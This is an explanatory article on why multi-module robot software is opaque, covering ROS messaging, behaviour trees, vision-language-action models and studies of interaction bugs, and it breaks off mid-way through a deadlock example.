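# Opacity of Multi-Module Robot Architectures and Its Effect on Reliability for Users and Developers

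## How a robot is built from modules, and what it means for it to be opaque

Most robots run many separate programs, called modules, at once. One turns camera images into a list of objects, another estimates where the robot is, another computes a route, and another drives the motors. A person watching the robot sees only the behaviour that the modules produce together, and when that behaviour goes wrong, it is often hard to tell which module was responsible. This difficulty is called opacity. It matters to the engineers who repair robots and to the people who live or work beside them, for somewhat different reasons.

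Suppose someone in the living room asks a home robot with wheels and one arm to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The robot stops halfway down the hallway.

The request passes through at least six modules. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A task planner breaks the text into steps: drive to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, drive back. Localisation compares laser readings with a stored map to estimate the robot's position. Navigation computes a route from that position and then a stream of wheel speeds. Person detection looks for people in the camera images so the robot can slow down near them. Arm control keeps the arm folded on the way and moves it to grasp the cup.

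Any of the six modules could have stopped the robot, and someone in the living room could not tell which, or whether the stop was a mistake. Perhaps the microphone picked up the word "stop" from a television, or the task planner dropped the kitchen step after an error. Localisation may have placed the robot inside a wall, from which no route exists. There could be a laundry basket in the way, or a coat on a hook that person detection classified as a person. The arm may have failed to fold, and the robot may have a rule against driving with its arm out. The robot may also have stopped correctly, because a child is standing just around the corner.

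### How modules exchange data

ROS, the open-source Robot Operating System, is the most widely used framework for connecting modules. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 1,579 companies that use it and reports that the current generation, ROS 2, made up 91.2% of ROS downloads in October 2025. In ROS, a module runs as a node. ROS 2's *Understanding nodes* says each node should have one purpose, such as controlling the wheel motors or publishing readings from a laser range-finder.

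Nodes communicate mainly through topics, services and actions. A topic is a named channel for continuous data. On the hallway robot, the laser node publishes its readings on a topic, and localisation and navigation both subscribe to it. Data on a topic flows one way, and several nodes can publish on the same topic. A service is a request with a reply, used for short jobs. For example, one node can send another a request to erase its map of obstacles and get a confirmation. An action is for jobs that take time, like driving to the kitchen. According to *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the client node sends a goal, which the server node accepts or rejects. The server reports progress while the job runs and returns a result at the end, and the client can cancel at any point.

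These differences affect what anyone can find out afterwards. A failed action returns a result, so the task planner at least receives a report that the drive to the kitchen failed. Topics return no result, so if localisation stops publishing, its subscribers just stop getting position estimates, and each reacts (or doesn't) in its own way. To help with this, ROS 2 can collect statistics on how old messages are when they arrive and how far apart they come, as *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* describes, but a developer has to switch them on for each subscription.

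### Choosing what to do next

Something also has to determine which action the robot performs at any moment. Three designs are common.

A state machine consists of states, each with its own controller, and transitions between them. For example, "driving to the kitchen" is a state, and arriving triggers the transition to "looking for the cup". The design is easy to read as long as everything goes to plan. To handle failures, the designer has to either add transitions for each one or route them all to a special state that inspects the situation and picks where to resume.

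A behaviour tree arranges the same actions as the leaves of a tree. The program runs through the tree from the root many times a second, and each leaf returns running, success or failure. Branch points combine these values. A sequence runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback tries its children in order until one succeeds. Game programmers invented the design because large state machines had become hard to change, as *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) recounts. A module in a tree only has to return whether it succeeded, and needs no information about what comes next.

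Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, controlled the same robot both ways, with identical low-level skills, on a task of fetching and placing objects. The robot's behaviour did not depend on which design was in charge. So the choice makes no difference to someone watching, but it does to the engineer who has to read and change the program. By their formulas a tree with ten actions has about 69 graphical elements. A fault-tolerant state machine with ten states has about 54, but every state that connects to all the others adds nine more, so two such states are enough to make it the larger drawing. (Industry still preferred state machines at the time.)

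Their paper also has a good example of a fault that isn't in any module. Suppose a tree checks "is the robot at the delivery point?" before "is the cube in its hand?". The robot drives to the delivery point empty-handed, then sets off for the cube. As soon as it leaves, the first check fails and sends it back. It repeats this indefinitely, although every action in the tree works.

For the hallway, the most useful tree is the default one in Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2. As Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* sets out, the robot recomputes its route once a second. If computing or following the route fails, the tree clears the relevant map of obstacles and tries again. If that doesn't help, it works through a list of recoveries, with a fresh attempt at driving after each one that succeeds:

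- clear both obstacle maps;
- turn on the spot by 1.57 radians, a quarter turn;
- wait five seconds;
- back up 30 centimetres.

The tree allows six retries before it reports failure. According to Nav2, this gives temporary problems, such as a crowd or a brief sensor fault, time to clear. A robot that stands still in a hallway for five seconds may therefore be working as its designers intended.

A second plausible cause, outside the tree, is Nav2's *Collision Monitor*. This separate safety node reads the sensors directly, bypasses the route planners and limits the speed commands on their way to the wheels. In the demonstration setup in *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot slows to 30% of its speed when more than three sensor points fall inside an outer box, and a smaller inner box covers obstacles close enough to require a stop. While the node holds the wheels still, the path-following action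 in the tree can keep returning "running".

The third design is the prioritised reactive plan. It consists of drives, each with a priority and a releaser, a sensor condition that must be met for the drive to run. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes such a plan for R5, a small tracked robot that their group at the University of Bath used in its experiments on live displays. R5 has six drives: sleep, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect humans, avoid obstacles in an emergency, and roam when nothing else applies. Two of them can keep it stopped. If the motors draw too much current, R5 stops, signals for help and waits. The sleep drive shuts it down for a fixed interval to save battery. This drive's priority starts very low and rises over time, and its releaser requires an obstacle nearby, so that the robot doesn't shut down in the middle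 of a room and trip someone. A robot with this plan could well stop beside a hallway wall for a reason unrelated to the cup.

### Robots that run on learned models

All three designs consist of parts that a programmer wrote and named. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, has far fewer of them. It is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further to output actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. They write the general form as

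$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own joint positions and the like, and $A_t$ for a short run of future actions. If one such network drove the hallway robot, "which module stopped it?" would have no good answer, because there would be no boundary inside the network at which to look.

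Single VLAs do poorly on long tasks, partly because they learn mostly from short recordings. Many developers therefore use a hierarchy in which one model plans and another moves. The planner outputs an intermediate result $z_t$, often a phrase such as "pick up the cup", and the second model turns it into movement:

$$\pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid \ell_t, I_{0:t}) \quad \text{and then} \quad \pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid z_t, q_t, I_t)$$

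where $I_{0:t}$ stands for all the camera images so far.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini Robotics 1.5, π0.5 and Helix among the systems built this way. The planner is slow, so each phrase stays in effect until a rule returns control to the planner. The rule may be a timer, a detector that checks whether the step succeeded, or the planner's own forecast of how long the step will take. In the paper's tests, the forecast performed worst and the detector performed consistently well, though the detector had access to the simulator's internal state, which inflated its results. The paper recommends a timer of four to eight seconds, so a robot might keep pursuing a step that no longer makes sense for that long.

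In these two formulas, the instruction reaches the motors only through the plan $z_t$, so reading the plan should reveal what the robot is trying to do. But real systems often have a second route from the instruction to the motors. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the lower model can usually also access the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction, and that training then doesn't force the lower model to rely on the plan. The paper reports a misalignment of this kind between planner and executor. A display of the current step is therefore rather weaker evidence of what the robot is doing than it appears.

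### Opacity, transparency and reliability

Opacity is the difficulty of telling, from the information available to an observer, which internal processes produced a robot's behaviour. An engineer with the robot's logs faces less opacity than a user at home, but still a good deal, because many different chains of events can leave the robot stationary.

Transparency means making the robot's internal state and decisions visible, especially while it runs. An explanation is an account of why the robot did something, usually in answer to a question. Usage of both terms varies. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft of the transparency standard IEEE 7001-2021, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) define transparency as a transfer of honest information "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", in a form that suits the recipient. They treat explainability as the part of transparency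 that non-experts can use. They also warn that an explanation doesn't necessarily make a robot's actions fully transparent, which is the main reason to distinguish the two terms.

A mental model is a person's working idea of what the robot can do, what it is doing and why. Wortham and colleagues stress that people form one whether or not the robot helps them. They tend to base it on what they know about humans and animals.

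A robot's actual reliability is how often it performs its task as intended, and its perceived reliability is how dependable people judge it to be. If the hallway robot delivers the cup on 95 trips out of 100 but pauses oddly on half of them, its actual reliability is 95%, yet its owner may still think it is broken. Another robot might seem dependable because it never pauses, yet bring the wrong cup every third time. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with actual reliability. Much writing on transparent robots treats the two kinds of reliability as one. For example, *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) lists explainability and transparency beside accuracy as critical aspects of a reliable robot. A status screen can raise actual reliability only through what somebody does after reading it, such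 as when an engineer finds a fault sooner or an owner moves the laundry basket.

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, distinguish three purposes of transparency. One is to report the robot's reliability, meaning how prone it is to error in the current conditions. They cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which users who got extra feedback about a system's failures learned when to rely on it.

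Another purpose is to expose unexpected behaviour, with an alert whenever the robot detects that it is acting abnormally. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the robot will detect its own misbehaviour. But detecting a problem is often easier than diagnosing it. For example, software can detect that the laser readings don't fit the map without identifying the cause. Alerts would not help much with Nav2's five-second wait, though, because the software treats that wait as normal operation.

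Theodorou and colleagues themselves favour exposing the robot's decision making all the time, in ordinary operation as well as in emergencies. A person should be able to ask about the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, and get an understandable answer. This would cover the five-second wait. But a reactive plan may call its elements thousands of times a minute, so showing everything to everyone would make the display useless.

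How much information a robot should show depends on the audience. To find and repair a fault, a developer needs to know which node sent the stop command, what its inputs were at that moment, and whether the error lies in that node or further upstream. This requires sensor readings. People without a technical background neither understand nor remember such readings, according to a field study by Tullio and colleagues that Theodorou and colleagues cite. A user needs to see what the robot is doing, whether it is working properly, and what to do next.

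The best evidence on what users want to know comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot did and how, and novices asked relatively more of these than experienced people. Participants rated questions about difficult hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly as the most important. "Why" questions, the main subject of research on explanation, had the second-lowest average rating. However, the participants mostly watched short demonstration videos, and only a few of the written scenarios contained a failure, so someone facing a motionless robot in a hallway may care much more about "why". Even then, "waiting for the hallway to clear, will try again in five seconds" would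 probably satisfy the person who wants the cup, while the engineer would still need the error code that triggered the wait.

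## Why the behaviour of the whole is hard to trace to its parts

To repair the hallway robot, an engineer has to work backwards from the stopped wheels to whatever caused the stop. That job comes up more often than the quality of the individual modules suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six modules does its part on 98% of trips, that the modules fail independently of one another, and that a trip succeeds only when all six do. The share of successful trips is then

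$$0.98^6 \approx 0.886$$

or about 89%. The robot fails roughly one trip in nine, although each module fails only one in fifty.

The assumption that the modules fail independently is probably false. An overloaded computer, for example, slows all six at once. The robot would succeed on 98% of trips if the modules only ever failed together, and on 88% if no two ever failed on the same trip. Assuming independence also makes repair look easier than it is, because it implies that about 95% of failed trips have exactly one faulty module for the engineer to find.

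The behaviour tree that Iovino and colleagues describe sends an empty-handed robot back and forth indefinitely, even though every action works correctly. A module that is right 98% of the time on good input may also do much worse when its input comes from a module that has just made a mistake.

### Connections that exist only at run time

In an ordinary program one function calls another by name, so a reader can follow the chain of calls through the source code. In ROS, by design, a node publishes on a topic without naming the nodes that will read it, and those nodes name only the topic. This makes parts easy to swap, since a new laser driver can publish on the old topic and nothing else has to change. But an engineer can't tell from the navigation source code which node supplies its position estimates, and has to inspect the robot while it runs or piece the answer together from configuration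 files.

Developers write topic names as plain text, and ROS matches them only after the nodes start. In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl (2024) sorted problems that developers had posted to ROS Answers, long the main help forum for ROS. In one, one end of a connection used the name `imu/data` and the other `imu_data`, so the subscriber never received the motion-sensor readings. ROS permits a topic without a publisher, and mistakes like this often produce no useful error message. Sometimes two nodes publish conflicting commands on a topic meant for only one publisher. If a test program left running on the hallway robot kept publishing a speed of zero, the motors would receive that command alongside those from navigation.

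A general-purpose node reads parameters that adapt it to a particular robot. If a developer misspells one, the node may use its default value without a warning. Start-up order also matters, because a node can publish a message before its subscriber has finished launching, and the message is then lost. So the same robot with the same files could start with complete data one day and be missing some the next.

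### Assumptions that the messages leave out

A ROS message type fixes the format of the data but only part of its meaning. Among the mismatches Canelas and colleagues list is a publisher that sends rotational speed in radians per second to a subscriber written for degrees per second. Both are plain numbers, so the message passes every format check. If the subscriber reads 0.5 radians per second as 0.5 degrees per second, the robot turns at about 1/57 of the intended speed, which would look to a user as if it had stopped.

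Reference frames cause similar trouble. Each sensor reports positions relative to itself, and ROS converts them using a stored description of where the robot's parts sit relative to one another. If a developer enters the wrong mounting position for the camera, the robot will place a person in the wrong part of the hallway even if person detection classifies every image correctly. It is hard to say which module is at fault, because the publisher and the subscriber each do what their developers intended and would each pass a test alone. According to Canelas and colleagues, ROS neither enforces nor documents most of these conventions.

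Timing is the assumption that an engineer is least likely to spot in a log. Take a person detection that is 200 milliseconds old when navigation receives it, on a robot driving at 0.8 metres per second (again invented numbers):

$$0.8\ \text{m/s} \times 0.2\ \text{s} = 0.16\ \text{m}$$

The robot is now 16 centimetres closer to the person than the message indicates. If the person is also walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the error grows to 40 centimetres. The recorded message would look fine, because the distance was correct when the camera took the picture. The delay is realistic, since *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation* (Zhai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 99 milliseconds for detecting objects and 95 for outlining them on a powerful desktop graphics card. The navigation module can correct for the delay if the message has a timestamp and the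 module's developer thought to use it.

A delay in one node can also cause a failure in another. In a case from Canelas and colleagues, a display node needed matching left and right camera images plus a third image that another node computed from the pair. The other node produced only two images a second. By the time each one was ready, newer images had pushed the original pair out of the queue, and the display node had nothing to match it with. A longer queue would solve this, but one that is too long delays messages, so the robot may receive older data.

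### Callbacks that run in varying order

A callback is a function that ROS runs when a message, request or reply arrives. A scheduler called the executor runs callbacks in an order that depends on when these inputs arrive. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in Nav2 where the localisation node received a new map and its callback freed the old map's memory. Meanwhile, a laser scan arrived and triggered a second callback, which tried to read the freed map and crashed the node. Each callback worked when nothing interrupted it. The crash occurred only if a scan arrived at a particular moment during the map update, so an engineer could repeat the trip many times without seeing it. Adding log statements may change the timing enough to make the fault disappear.

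A scheduling fault can also stop a node from sending messages without crashing it. In MAVROS, which links ROS to drone autopilots, one callback waited for another to finish, but the developers had put both in a group whose callbacks cannot run at the same time, so neither could proceed. To the rest of the robot, a node in this state looks much like one that has no messages to send.

### Errors that later modules hide or amplify

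Even when every message arrives on time and in the right units, the modules' errors can be impossible to separate. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example from outside robotics, a system that captions photographs using three learned components in sequence. A detector lists the objects it finds, a language model composes 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranker picks the one that best fits the picture.

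For one photograph, the system produced a caption about a blender sitting on a cake, although the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed one with a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the ranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the error, so it could not be clearly traced to any one of them.

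Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, so the new caption described a person wearing them, although the picture showed no person. An engineer who judged the repair by the caption would have concluded that the original detector was better.

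Nushi and colleagues then paid online workers to correct one component's output at a time, ran the remaining components on the corrected output, and measured the effect on the captions. Fixing the ranker improved the system by 27%, fixing the detector by 18% and fixing the language model by 3%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. This is fairly strong evidence that knowing how the parts work isn't enough to tell which one limits the whole, though it comes from a single system.

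Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace the difficulty to missing specifications. Their contrast is a program that computes taxes. One part works out income, the next deductions, and the last writes the report. Each output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so the first part with a wrong output is to blame. A learned detector has no such specification. Its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time and expect later parts to cope. Suppose person detection on the hallway robot gives the coat on the hook a 57% chance of being a person, and navigation stops for anything above 50%. The detector was unsure, as it should have been, and the threshold is a sensible precaution. There may be no fact about which of them made the mistake. (Ordinary software often lacks written specifications too, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge, but its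 developers can usually work one out when they need it.)

Parts can also affect each other through the physical world. A heater, a ceiling fan and a motorised window in the same room interact through the air, whatever their software does. On a robot, hard braking can shake the camera and blur the images used for person detection. No topic connects the brakes to the camera, so a diagram of the modules would not show this influence.

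*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of robots in people's homes that show how an error can grow. When a robot approached a door at an angle, noise in its depth camera could fill the doorway with false obstacles on the map, making a whole room unreachable. The planner then found no route, which was correct for the map it had.

Errors can also vanish. If a false obstacle blocks the route, Nav2 deletes it by clearing the obstacle map, and the trip succeeds after a pause. Unless the robot was recording its maps, the engineer has nothing left to examine.

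### Different faults that produce the same stop

Suppose the engineer has four explanations for the stop and, from experience with this robot, gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The numbers are invented, and each cause always makes the robot stop. Watching it stop therefore tells the engineer nothing about which cause is at work, because all four predicted it equally well. The engineer then reads one internal signal, localisation's own estimate of its uncertainty. It is high with probability 0.9 when localisation is at fault and 0.1 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a high reading gives

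$$P(\text{localisation} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

| Possible cause | Before looking | After seeing the stop | After a high uncertainty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation has lost its position | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| People are blocking the hallway | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The arm has failed to fold | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
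| The microphone picked up "stop" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A single high reading of localisation uncertainty can separate causes that look the same from outside, but only because the other causes rarely produce one. People standing around a robot also hide the walls from its laser, which makes localisation less certain even when it is working properly. If a crowd also produced a high reading with probability 0.9, the same reading would put the probability of a localisation fault at 0.55 and of a crowd at 0.41. An internal signal is useful to the extent that it separates the possible causes, and interactions between modules tend to make that separation less clear.

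### Would a single network be easier to inspect?

The main objection to the argument so far is that dividing a robot into modules can also make it easier to inspect. In the calculation, the uncertainty reading was available only because localisation is a separate module with its own output. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) argues that the signals between modules also serve as representations that people can understand, such as the planned path. A network that goes straight from camera images to wheel speeds has no planned path to display. Kadam and Parsa likewise call the decision process of VLAs less transparent than that of modular systems, though they add that modular systems usually need a lot of engineering for each new task.

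The home experiments of Gervet and colleagues were long the main evidence for modules. A wheeled robot searched for objects such as a couch or a potted plant in six unfamiliar homes, making 60 trips with each of three designs. The modular design with learned parts succeeded on 90% of trips, compared with 81% in simulation. A classical modular design, which explored the nearest unseen area, succeeded on 80%. An end-to-end network fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes. The network worked directly on camera images, which look quite different in simulation, while the learned exploration module worked on a map of object categories, which looks much the same in both settings.

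The designs differed just as much in how easily the researchers could explain their failures. They traced five of the modular robot's six failures to the depth sensor. For the network, they could describe only what the robot did. It often detected the object but failed to stop near it, or went back to places it had already visited. However, mislabelled objects caused more than half of the modular design's failures in simulation, but none in the real homes. An engineer who relied on the modular design's readable signals in simulation alone would have repaired the wrong module.

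Success rates no longer favour one design so consistently. In a comparison by Zhai and colleagues on searches of simulated multi-floor buildings, the best end-to-end method succeeds 72.9% of the time on one standard set of buildings, and their own modular system 65.8%. On a second set, the end-to-end method drops to 13.6% and the modular system to 42.6%. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) still lists the need for large amounts of data and the difficulty of moving from simulation to reality as a major weakness of end-to-end methods. Systems that combine the two designs also do well. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) reports that adding a classical motion planner, with no new training, gave a mean score 113% higher than that of a leading VLA on long household tasks. These results don't show which design is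 easier to inspect, because a robot that succeeds often can still fail in ways that are hard to explain.

Modules make a system easier to inspect because an engineer can replace one and see what changes. When Zhai and colleagues gave their system perfect object recognition, its success rate rose from 65.8% to 80.6%. They could also examine individual steps. In 50 trips that required a change of floor, the robot always reached the staircase and never chose the wrong floor, but it crossed the stairs only 42% of the time, so an engineer would know to work on stair crossing first.

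Their results also show the limits of the method. The 14.8-point gain came from an exploration module that had trained with perfect recognition. When the module had trained with the ordinary detector, the same replacement raised success by 8.8 points, from 65.1% to 73.9%. So the share of failures attributed to recognition depends on how another module learned to use its output, much as with the caption system.

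*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of both kinds of design in simulated kitchens. In one design, a vision-language model writes a short program that names the target and sets a clearance and a speed for each obstacle, and a conventional planner carries it out. The researchers could assign failures to a stage for the least successful of the eight models they tested this way. In 82.9% of the failures analysed, the program named a target that the software couldn't match to any object in the scene, and in the rest there was no usable program or target. The other design, which uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), failed 3,748 times, always by reaching the time limit. The researchers could report whether the robot was standing still, moving without getting closer, or still approaching when time ran out,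 but this doesn't explain why it failed.

But readable values can mislead. In the same experiments, Bae and colleagues asked one model to set its clearances and speeds in a separate step. It ranked the obstacles almost perfectly, with the most caution for people and pets and the least for sturdy things like boxes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ranking scored 0.97, but the robot's actual motion scored only 0.39. The clearance kept the robot outside the distance at which the speed limit applied. For example, if a program tells the robot to slow down within 30 centimetres of a baby but also to stay at least 50 centimetres away, the robot never gets close enough to slow down. An engineer reading the program would find a sensible speed limit, but these limits didn't take effect on a single trip. The same problem arises when a movement model ignores a plan.

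The other half of the objection, that an end-to-end network has no meaningful signals, is weaker than it was. VLAs also have parts. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a backbone that encodes the scene and the instruction, and an action head that turns the result into motor commands. The backbone passes the action head a long list of numbers. No developer has assigned these numbers a meaning, but researchers can try to find one afterwards.

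When a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or started to close too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing such causes in three vision-language-action models (VLAs). The method records the network's internal activity and trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite it as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It names a feature from a fixed list, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next", only if the named fact is nearly always true when the feature is active, and counts the name as valid only if this still holds on new attempts. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the method reports an early decision to close.

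Some of the named features do drive the robot's movements. Forcing single features on in OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, made the arm move in the named direction at least 92% of the time for 12 of 14 motions, compared with at most 25% before. In simulation, features in another model, π0.5, also detected 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts.

The tool was much worse at explaining failures than at detecting them, so for now an engineer using it would often learn that a VLA is failing without learning why. The written diagnosis named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, and in 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could score when a real robot placed a pot and its lid on a stove. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of the task, so a longer list may help.

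Two other approaches do not try to explain how the network works internally. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) fits a simpler, transparent model alongside the network to trace which sensor has gone wrong. Its evidence comes from one policy in simulation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) estimates which training demonstrations made the robot succeed or fail. This may be more practical for a learned robot, because its developers can remove a bad demonstration but have no faulty line of code to correct.

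Modular robots are therefore still easier for an engineer to inspect if the fault shows up in a recorded signal, but faults in how modules fit together often do not. The choice of design matters less to the person waiting for the cup. Love and colleagues note that users generally do not know about the modules and ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, rather than why its position estimate failed. To answer the user's question from a localisation reading, a person or another piece of software must first connect the reading to the stop in the hallway.

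## What bug reports show about faults between modules

Any of these mechanisms could stop a robot in a hallway, but some may be rare. Developers' bug reports give a rough idea of which ones occur in practice and how they affect a robot.

*Results of the Survey* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) was an early attempt to collect such records, and it relied on developers' memory. In January 2015, 61 robotics developers, most of them at universities, answered questions about how their systems fail. One group reported that their systems typically ran for minutes to a few hours between failures, and the other reported days to weeks. The survey could not explain this split. Developers rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failure. Configuration, coordination between parts, deployment, communication between programs and ordinary logic errors came next.

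Of the 21 bugs that developers chose as representative and described in detail, however, 10 were basic programming errors such as memory leaks, and only 4 involved communication between programs. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice a crash inside one component immediately and consider it routine, so they don't count it as a system failure. If so, faults between components are overrepresented among the failures that developers remember.

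The developers searched for causes mostly with print statements and log files, and rarely used automatic fault detection. One developer went through several log files in parallel, comparing what one program had sent with what the other had used, and discovered that a planner was working with outdated data. Another developer's robot crashed on start-up. Two standard debugging tools found nothing, because the developer ran them on a desktop PC, where the error did not occur, and the cause was found by accident.

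### Interaction bugs in ten ROS projects

Chen and colleagues instead used written reports to study interaction bugs, which are software faults in how modules work with each other, with hardware or with the surroundings. They chose ten active ROS projects with large public records, including Nav2 and MoveIt 2, a package that plans arm movements. These projects had 1,402 closed reports with a bug label. Chen and colleagues searched the reports for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", then checked the results manually and found 364 interaction bugs. Three researchers reviewed the report, discussion and repair for a random third of these, 121 bugs.

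Of the 121 bugs, 83 involved interactions inside the ROS system, 18 involved the hardware and 20 involved the environment. If the sample is typical, about 250 of the 1,402 reports, or 18%, describe a fault in how parts of the robot's software interact.

That 18% is a share of bug reports, and it could be far from the share of failures on working robots, because a bug that stops a thousand robots every day counts as one report, the same as a bug that stops one robot once. The keyword search must also have missed reports that describe such a fault in other words. Because they wanted to know the causes, Chen and colleagues dropped every report that had no repair or that they couldn't fully understand, so their sample contains only bugs that somebody managed to explain. In the older survey, two of the 21 representative bugs were either never explained or solved by luck. Bugs like those are the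 most opaque, and a study of closed reports will mostly leave them out.

The 83 bugs inside the ROS system had these causes:

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong wiring of nodes and topics | 23 | A node starts without its robot's name prefix and looks for topics that don't exist |
| Misuse of an interface | 17 | A camera node leaves out one dimension of a detected object |
| Poor synchronisation | 12 | One callback frees a map that another is reading |
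| Misuse of the executor | 11 | A developer forgets to register a node, so its callbacks never run |
| Mishandled parameters | 7 | An option still affects the robot's turning radius after a developer has switched it off |
| Mishandled states | 7 | A second request to start a running camera crashes the software |
| Other | 6 | Unanswered requests pile up until they fill the memory |

Not all of these faults are strictly between modules. The map crash happened inside a single node, as do many executor faults. In all of them, each piece of code looks reasonable on its own, and the fault appears only when something else happens at the same time.

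Half of the 18 hardware bugs came from poor hardware management. In one, two controllers claimed the same arm joint, and control of the arm failed. Faulty collision detection was the most common cause of the 20 environmental bugs, accounting for nine. The environmental category is rather loose. In one case, a route planner crashed when several obstacles approached the robot, but the cause was an ordinary programming error in one function, which drew lines on the map and could not handle a line that started and ended at the same point.

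The repairs were often small. Chen and colleagues identified 22 standard repairs that covered 73 of the 121 bugs, and developers fixed all eight naming mismatches in the sample by correcting the names. In ROBUST, an earlier study of 221 ROS bugs, failures often spanned several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file, according to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). Developers therefore probably spend most of their effort finding the fault. A repair that passes every test can still leave a fault in place. In *RoboDx* (2026), Dan used a language model to repair simulated robots. On robots with two faults, 49 repairs passed every driving test, but only 17 of them removed both faults.

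### What the bugs did to the robots

Chen and colleagues could tell how the bug affected the robot in 86 of the 121 cases. The other 35 reports included a repair but not enough information to determine the bug's effect. Engineers have trouble tracing a symptom, such as stopped wheels, back to a fault, and these reports show that it can also be hard to work out the symptom from a known fault.

The software crashed in 27 of the 86 cases, and the robot failed to start in 11. Developers will at least notice these failures. But a crash often spreads from one node to others that depend on it, so the first crashed node they find may not be the one at fault.

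The effect was less obvious in the remaining 48 cases, which made up more than half of the total. In 16 of them, the robot misjudged its own position or its surroundings. In eight, it did something other than what the user had commanded, such as stopping at the first point of a route instead of completing it. In four, it planned paths straight through obstacles, and in seven, it could not properly end an action.

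Two bugs made the robot ignore a task without notifying anyone. The person waiting for the cup can't tell what went wrong, because a robot that has dropped the request looks the same as one that never received it. That person will probably ask again. Two more bugs made the robot reject every task, which is just as useless but easier to diagnose, since the program that sent the task receives a refusal. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often robots lose requests.

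One of the Nav2 bugs could have caused the stop in the hallway. When an obstacle suddenly blocked a robot's path, an error in the behaviour tree kept the route from updating every second as usual. The robot started its recovery actions, hesitated in front of the obstacle for a long time, and only then found a way round. A bystander could not have distinguished this delay from the pauses Nav2's designers intended, and even an engineer might have attributed it to a crowded hallway.

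### A naming mismatch

The three faults below are traced from cause to visible behaviour. The simplest is a naming mismatch, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with software from a robot called Robucar. Its laser node publishes readings on the topic `/robot0/scan`, and a second node subscribes to that topic, builds a map from the readings and estimates the robot's position on it. A mismatch arises if a developer changes the laser node to publish on `/robot0/laser_scan` but forgets to update the second node's subscription.

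Both nodes start normally, but ROS treats the two names as separate topics. The laser node publishes good readings to a topic with no subscriber, while the mapping node waits for its first reading on a topic with no publisher. The mapping node therefore publishes neither a map nor a position, and every node that needs one of these waits too.

On the hallway robot, navigation would then have no position to plan from. An engineer would see navigation fail first, trace the failure back to localisation, find that it has no data, and probably suspect the laser, even though the laser is working.

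### A deadlock

In a deadlock, two pieces of code each wait for the other, as the two MAVROS callbacks did. The ROS 2 documentation's *Using Callback Groups* demonstrates the same pattern with two nodes. One node offers a service that only replies. The other, the client, has a timer that should call the service once a second.

1. The timer fires. Its callback sends a request and waits for the result.
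2. The service node receives the request and replies.
3. Before the client can use the reply, a second callback has to run in the client node. ROS creates this callback itself, so the developer may not know that it exists.
4. Both callbacks belong to the node's default group, which allows only one of them to run at a time. The timer's callback is still running, because it is waiting for the result, so the second callback never starts.

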